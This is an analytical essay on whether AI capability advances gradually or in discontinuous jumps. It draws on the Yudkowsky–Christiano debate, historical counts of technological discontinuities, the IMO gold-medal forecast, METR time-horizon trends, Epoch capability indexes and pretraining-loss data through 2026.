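Yudkowsky accepted that breakthroughs have precursors but denied that a precursor's effects are proportional to how close it is to the breakthrough. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago in 1942, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power. His main example was the rise of humans. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, but the same brains could also design nuclear power stations. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery but have had far less than a tenth of the impact.

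Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting for the ability to build power stations, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful. Alexander compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Sales shoot up when it finally does, but a company that cares about profit would not have missed such an easy gain for so long. Yudkowsky replied that this gives a reason to discount the human case but no reason to expect smooth progress. The human case still shows that a fairly small change in a brain's design can make possible a very wide range of abilities.

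Yudkowsky's reactor example shows that Christiano's argument works only if a slightly worse version of a technology is almost as useful. This is true of most phones and cars, but not of a bridge that reaches nine tenths of the way across a river. Christiano can reply that AI has so many uses that each small improvement will be valuable for some of them. That is plausible for commercial software, but less plausible for a task that an AI must complete without any human help.

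Yudkowsky also expected AI systems to speed up their own development. The effect of such feedback depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If C is capability, a simple model is

dC/dt = kC^p,

where k and p are constants. The growth rate stays constant if p is 1 and falls over time if p is less than 1. If p is greater than 1, the growth rate keeps rising and C goes to infinity at a finite date. A forecaster who knows only that feedback exists does not know p. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that predictions of a rapid rise to superintelligence rest on growth assumptions of this kind with too little support. The research group AI Impacts made a similar point in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*: positive feedback is common, but it rarely runs fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else.

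### Counting past jumps

AI Impacts also searched the history of technology for jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, measures a discontinuity in years of earlier progress. If a measure rises from x₀ to x₁ over t years, and had been rising by r a year, the size of the jump is

D = (x₁ − x₀)/r − t.

For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been gaining 2 a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it reached 100 years, and robust if they judged it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

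*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends and finds at least one large, robust jump in 12 of them, or 32 percent. It also describes the ten events responsible.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
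| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
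| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

The size of each jump depends on the curve that the researchers extended. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend fitted to British warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper, hyperbolic curve that those ships had been following.

Some of the jumps came from steady progress towards a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly all the way. The first to do so non-stop was about four times as fast as the best liner. A ballistic missile has to travel at several thousand knots to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. As AI Impacts points out, anyone following the speed of rockets could have seen this coming. These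 cases support Yudkowsky's claim that small improvements can have sudden effects, although people who tracked the right quantity had warning of them.

Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress, and a forecaster who resumes the old trend from a higher starting point will underestimate later progress.

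AI Impacts (2019) said it chose cases without a formal procedure and deliberately looked for discontinuous ones, so its 32 percent is not a base rate for technology in general. The group called the figure a "loose upper bound". It found no jump of more than ten years in computer chess between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in image recognition from AlexNet, the neural network that won a leading competition in 2012, but it had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

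In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere (2020) tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 12 of them, or 24 percent, had undergone a big discontinuity, and guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 8 percent. For AI he raised the estimate to about 30 percent, but admitted that he had no principled way to do so. His sample is fairer, but he classified each technology by his own judgment after a quick look, mostly at its Wikipedia article.

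Sempere brought his 24 percent to the 2021 discussion, where the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had been using about 5 percent for a jump in AI. Shah accepted 24 percent as a reasonable estimate for a big jump at some point in a technology's history, but gave four reasons for a lower figure here:

- The dispute is about a jump near human level in particular.
- Researchers have worked on AI for sixty years and have probably made many of the easy discoveries.
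- Nobody had identified anything that should cause a jump, as people could for nuclear weapons.
- The jump in question is much larger than most of Sempere's.

Together these would take him well below 5 percent, before he allowed for the chance that his whole approach was wrong.

The first reason accounts for much of the reduction. If a technology's history has five stages and a jump is equally likely in each, a 24 percent chance of a jump over the whole history becomes about 5 percent for any one stage. But Yudkowsky denies that human level is a stage like the others, so dividing the chance equally assumes part of what is in dispute. The sixty years of effort may well have used up easy discoveries, but even if they included no jumps, they would be weak evidence that jumps are rare. By the calculation used earlier for asteroid impacts, sixty years without a jump would still leave open a rate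 of one every twenty years.

### Steam engines, bookshops and the Sun

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted that such counts had much bearing on AI. He compared relying on the general base rate to worrying, inside a bookshop, that most shops do not sell books. He imagined people in 1800 who learn that a new kind of physics will one day make it possible to destroy a city with one bomb. To estimate how much more damage the bomb could do, they should study whatever physics they can. They would learn almost nothing from the modest effects of the first steam engine and the first telescope, because the power of a bomb depends on how it works. Bensinger thought the effect of the first AI able to do science likewise depends on what scientific reasoning can achieve.

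Shah replied that if jumps are rare in many fields, there may be a common reason that nobody has identified. A forecaster can expect that reason to apply to AI until some detail suggests otherwise. For example, most people would think it unlikely that a stranger called Alice keeps a fake skeleton at home, but they would raise their estimate if they learned that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Shah said that new physics would be such a detail for a bomb, but he saw no equivalent for AI.

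Bensinger accepted the form of this argument but thought it too weak to make a jump in AI very improbable. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the funder Open Philanthropy, objected to Bensinger's view on the grounds that many start-ups have a plausible story about how the facts of physics or biology will let them transform an industry, and very few succeed. A forecaster who ignores base rates whenever the outcome depends on unknown facts would seemingly have to give all of these companies a good chance.

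Shah's unknown reason is a claim of uniformity across technologies, and the variety of trends in the AI Impacts study gives it some support. But none of those technologies could take over the work of inventing the next one, so the record includes no test under the condition that Yudkowsky thinks matters most. AI Impacts had also excluded cases in which a measure rises from zero, such as the first scooter of a new model. The group argued that an important invention should also cause a jump in some broader existing measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That is a sensible check, but it relies on someone having chosen and tracked the right measure.

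A reader of the discussion offered an analogy for the catastrophist argument. A gradualist physicist in 1870 would expect explosives to improve bit by bit from gunpowder and dynamite. A catastrophist would point to the Sun. A Sun made of coal would burn out in about 5,000 years, and even gravitational contraction, which Kelvin favoured, could not keep it shining for as long as many geologists thought the Earth had existed. The Sun must therefore have a much richer source of energy, and it would be a strange coincidence if the first device to use that source were only about as powerful as dynamite.

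The catastrophist would have been right, but the Sun showed only that matter could hold an enormous store of energy, not that anyone could release it quickly enough to make a bomb. The Sun itself releases energy slowly, at about a fifth of a milliwatt per kilogram, thousands of times less than a human body. Human brains likewise show that general intelligence is possible, but not how suddenly engineers will achieve it.

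The analogy also fails at its strongest point, because a calculation ruled out every known fuel for the Sun, but none rules out that brains do the same kind of thing as artificial neural networks on a larger scale. Shah saw no reason to think that the two differ in kind. Bensinger did not claim that intelligence needs unknown physics. He thought it was enough for his argument that humans had already changed the world by being generally intelligent. But humans are at most one case of such a change, and the two camps disagree about whether it was a jump in brains or a gradual build-up of culture.

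### Can either side be wrong?

Some critics complain that catastrophists can escape any comparison by saying that AI is different. Catastrophists can reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would get around the obstacles past technologies met, and that if present systems do not behave as predicted, the prediction was about later ones. No observation made before the event could then count against the forecast. The complaint is fair against anyone who cannot say what would change their mind, but it does not make every old case relevant. Nobody built electricity or the telephone to automate all mental work, for example, so the fact that they did not do so is not a relevant comparison.

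Gradualists can also protect their view from refutation, because someone who searches long enough after the event can usually find a measure that rose smoothly. A commenter on Sempere's post objected that by this standard even the Industrial Revolution was continuous. Other commenters disagreed about whether GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was a jump. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, about ten times as many as the largest language model of a few months earlier. Yet its accuracy at predicting text was close to what researchers expected for a model of that size. The answer therefore depends on whether a forecaster tracks parameter count or accuracy, and the test is fair only if the forecaster chooses the measure before seeing the result.

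For similar reasons, another critic argues that "continuous" is the wrong word for what the gradualists believe. The early part of an S-shaped curve gives little indication of where it will level off, even though the curve is continuous, while the next step of a staircase is easy to predict after a few even ones, even though a staircase is discontinuous. Both camps can also describe progress as a series of separate discoveries, which gradualists expect to be frequent and small and catastrophists expect to be rare and large. They disagree about whether AI will go on improving as it has so far, which can be answered only once someone has named a measure and a date. Christiano's doubling test names a measure, but it may give no result until the change is under way. He and Yudkowsky struggled to find earlier tests on which their predictions differed, though they recorded different odds on an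 AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

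## How forecasts from past AI trends have fared

### Gold at the olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to directly testing their views when they gave odds on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for school pupils. They first gave the odds in November 2021, and Christiano restated the terms in a post the following February. The AI had to win gold at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, exist before that contest, and keep to the contestants' time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. Christiano also gave less than a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under his rules would usually be the sixth.

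AI systems reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the last year the forecast allowed. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved the first five of the six problems, earning 35 points out of 42, exactly the score needed for gold. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours each. The contest's markers graded DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

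Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so it favours his view by at least 2 to 1. A reader who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 67 percent. If no AI had won, the ratio would have been about 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, and the same reader should have given Christiano's view only 52 percent.

The result is also better evidence about how fast AI improves than about whether it improves in jumps. In 2024, two DeepMind systems working together scored 28 points, one point short of gold, although people had to translate the problems into a formal language for them and some solutions took up to three days. A slightly worse version did come first, as Christiano's general argument predicts, but he was wrong about how soon the better one would follow.

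Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued that same November about how much a single result can prove. They were discussing EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought that a large enough gain in learning speed would falsify Christiano's view. Christiano guessed that the field had improved about fourfold one year and twofold the next, so another fourfold gain did not seem extraordinary. He told Yudkowsky that "you just can't win that much by citing isolated events" to which he would have given a 10 percent chance. He said a big application of AI that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. The olympiad result did not fit that description, since two of the best-funded companies in the industry reached the same score in the same month.

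### Longer tasks

A long series of measurements allows more tests of forecasts than a single contest does. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long people take to complete software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. It calls this length the AI's time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year.

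In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, used this trend to predict the year ahead. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the figure to 24 in case growth had sped up. Within weeks METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative.

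At one doubling every seven months, going from five hours to 12 would take nearly nine months, but it took two and a half. The new model was therefore about half a year ahead of trend, far less than the century that AI Impacts required for a large discontinuity. Even that half year is uncertain, because METR's suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, which left a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

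Over several models, time horizons show a faster trend and no clear jump. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and noted no very large jumps in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's early 2026 revision of its own estimate, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models. Time horizons grow tenfold each year at that rate, compared with 3.3-fold at the historical rate. METR published its latest update in November 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on the earlier plot at four months and says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

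The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures sped up. On those three, reasoning models made a modest one-off gain over earlier models and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, fits a single straight line. That test gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions.

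An industry-wide trend can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that runs into 2026, separates scores on Epoch's index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress about doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did in late 2025, with a roughly straight line before and after each change. On this reading, two companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, at different times, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up. Its newest model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

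### Prediction error

The sharpest break of 2026 is in a different quantity. Companies first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how they score it. For each token in a test text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average

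ℓ = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

over all n tokens, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models on its own unpublished code and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The figures cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it.

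This too is a change of slope. A year at the new rate would cover seven years of progress at the earlier rate, and so count as a six-year discontinuity. The ratio is also imprecise, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's figure ranges from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend.

Much of the ratio comes from how slow the first period was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and then two years of research produced gains all at once in a model of about March 2026. Anthropic's data fit that account fairly well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model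 capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve, which according to Techkoll bends less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. If gw is right, extending the new slope treats gains from a backlog of research as a lasting rate of improvement.

Some of the shape may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not account for OpenAI's switch, with GPT-4o, to a method that puts more text into each token. This makes each token harder to predict, so an uncorrected series would understate the progress made before 2026.

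Neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in early 2026. Two years earlier, the indexes had accelerated without a matching change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Their losses were about equal, but they scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan notes, does not affect loss. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer, which would raise their index scores without changing their loss. A forecaster who followed only one of these measures would have missed either the 2024 acceleration in the indexes or the change in loss in early 2026.

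### How the scale can make a jump

Even when loss falls steadily, a useful ability can appear suddenly. Suppose a task has one acceptable answer, k tokens long. The chance that the model writes it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the average loss on that answer is ℓ, the chance is

P = e^(−kℓ).

For an answer of 100 tokens, a steady fall in loss gives these results:

| Year | Loss per token | Chance of a correct answer |
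|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.09% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 37% |

Someone who tried the task a hundred times a year would probably see at most one success in the first three years, then a handful in the fourth and dozens in the fifth. Yet the chance of success grows by the same factor of 7.4 every year, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The effect is seldom this strong in real tasks, because they usually have many acceptable answers and a model can correct its mistakes. It is strongest for long tasks that fail on a single error.

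Anyone following the loss had some warning of the fifth year, but only if they also knew what level of loss the task required, which is rarely known. When OpenAI published its curve, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it. In 2021 he had suggested a more meaningful unit, namely how much more data or computing power the older method would need to match the new one.

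Time horizons have a similar problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In this reanalysis, difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system that improved at an even pace would move quickly through the first range and then seem to slow down.

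Other errors do less harm to a forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed to complete the tasks. A systematic error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are too long by the same factor, they still double at the same rate. The date when AI can complete tasks of a given length would shift by only a few months, provided the error does not grow with task length.

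### What a forecaster should extend

All these series concern tasks on which AI systems already have some success. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation often works well for such tasks, but argues that it fails for tasks AI cannot yet do. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the researcher Andrew Ng, did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions. Economists repeatedly assumed that future AI would be a better version of current AI. Erdil finds the same assumption in Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks exposed to language models (about 20 percent) by the share of those worth automating (23 percent) and by the saving on each, which leaves out tasks that AI becomes able to do later.

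Erdil would start from the human brain instead, since it shows what is sufficient for any task that people can do. By his estimates, developers already have the computing power and, for most tasks, the data that a brain uses, but lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one with at most 10⁴⁵ operations. Developers had used perhaps 10³⁰, and might multiply that by 1,000 before 2030. That would cover three of the 15 factors of ten between the two figures, so if the right algorithm is equally likely to turn up at each factor, the chance of finding it by then is 20 percent. Erdil halves this to 10 percent to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because engineers have options that evolution lacked.

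The argument shows why a list of current abilities should not be treated as a limit on future ones. The 10 percent figure is much less well supported, because it depends on spreading the probability evenly over factors of ten, and Erdil's only reason for doing so is that nothing better is available. The record he cites is also lopsided, since he lists several extrapolations that failed, while his best-known example of the alternative, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, has not yet reached its date.

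Other forecasters expect the curves to flatten soon, since no exponential can continue forever. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander agrees that growth must end but argues that we can't infer from this when it will. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released did not fit the prediction.

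Alexander thinks the best forecast comes from understanding what drives a trend. For someone who has no such understanding, he recommends Lindy's Law, by which a process will typically last as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has run for T years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

P = s / (T + s).

He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is 7 and the chance of an end within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent. But under the rule, T is the time since the trend last changed. By Epoch AI's index that was April 2024, which makes T about 2 and raises the chance of another change within two years to 50 percent. That change could as easily be a further acceleration as a slowdown, so the higher figure doesn't support a forecast of flattening. The rule gives no firm forecast until someone has chosen a measure.

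### Feedback and adoption

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the acceleration that many forecasters expect when AI improves itself. One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find, as with computer chips, where keeping density growing at its historical rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance in areas such as chess. That second reason depends on how performance is measured, because chess ratings are logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. The first reason is stronger, since it concerns the effort needed for each further step.

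Some evidence on self-improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November. According to Newsroom America, the study found that AI might be doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress. It also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In the feedback model dC/dt = kC^p, a single doubling of pace could come from a larger k, for example through a better training method, and would not show that p is greater than 1. That would require growth to keep speeding up as capability rises. The straight lines that nostalgebraist describes show no sign of this so far, although the same results could form a curve on an index with a different scale. Thorstad's complaint that the growth assumption lacks support still stands,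 but the data do not refute the assumption.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will affect the economy slowly. They distinguish the invention of a method from its use in products and its spread through workplaces, and expect the spread to take decades. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from it for about 40 years, until their owners redesigned buildings and working practices around electric motors. Because this claim is about adoption, it could be true even if AI capability jumped.

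The AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, answered them later that year in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argued that adoption was already fast, and that doctors and other professionals were using chatbots in high-stakes work without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. This is a fair objection to using electricity as a precedent, because people can start using a chatbot without constructing a new building. It is a weaker objection to the claim that large gains in output come only after the work itself has changed.

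Evidence from inside AI companies, where adoption should be easiest, gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times the length OpenAI observed and 41 times the length Google observed. Naam also finds that from June to October, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, though four months is a short record. The trend would still be useful if the gap were constant. A smaller study, which METR summarises in its *Notes*, suggests one cause of the gap. It found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. In METR's November update, its staff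 found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended work.
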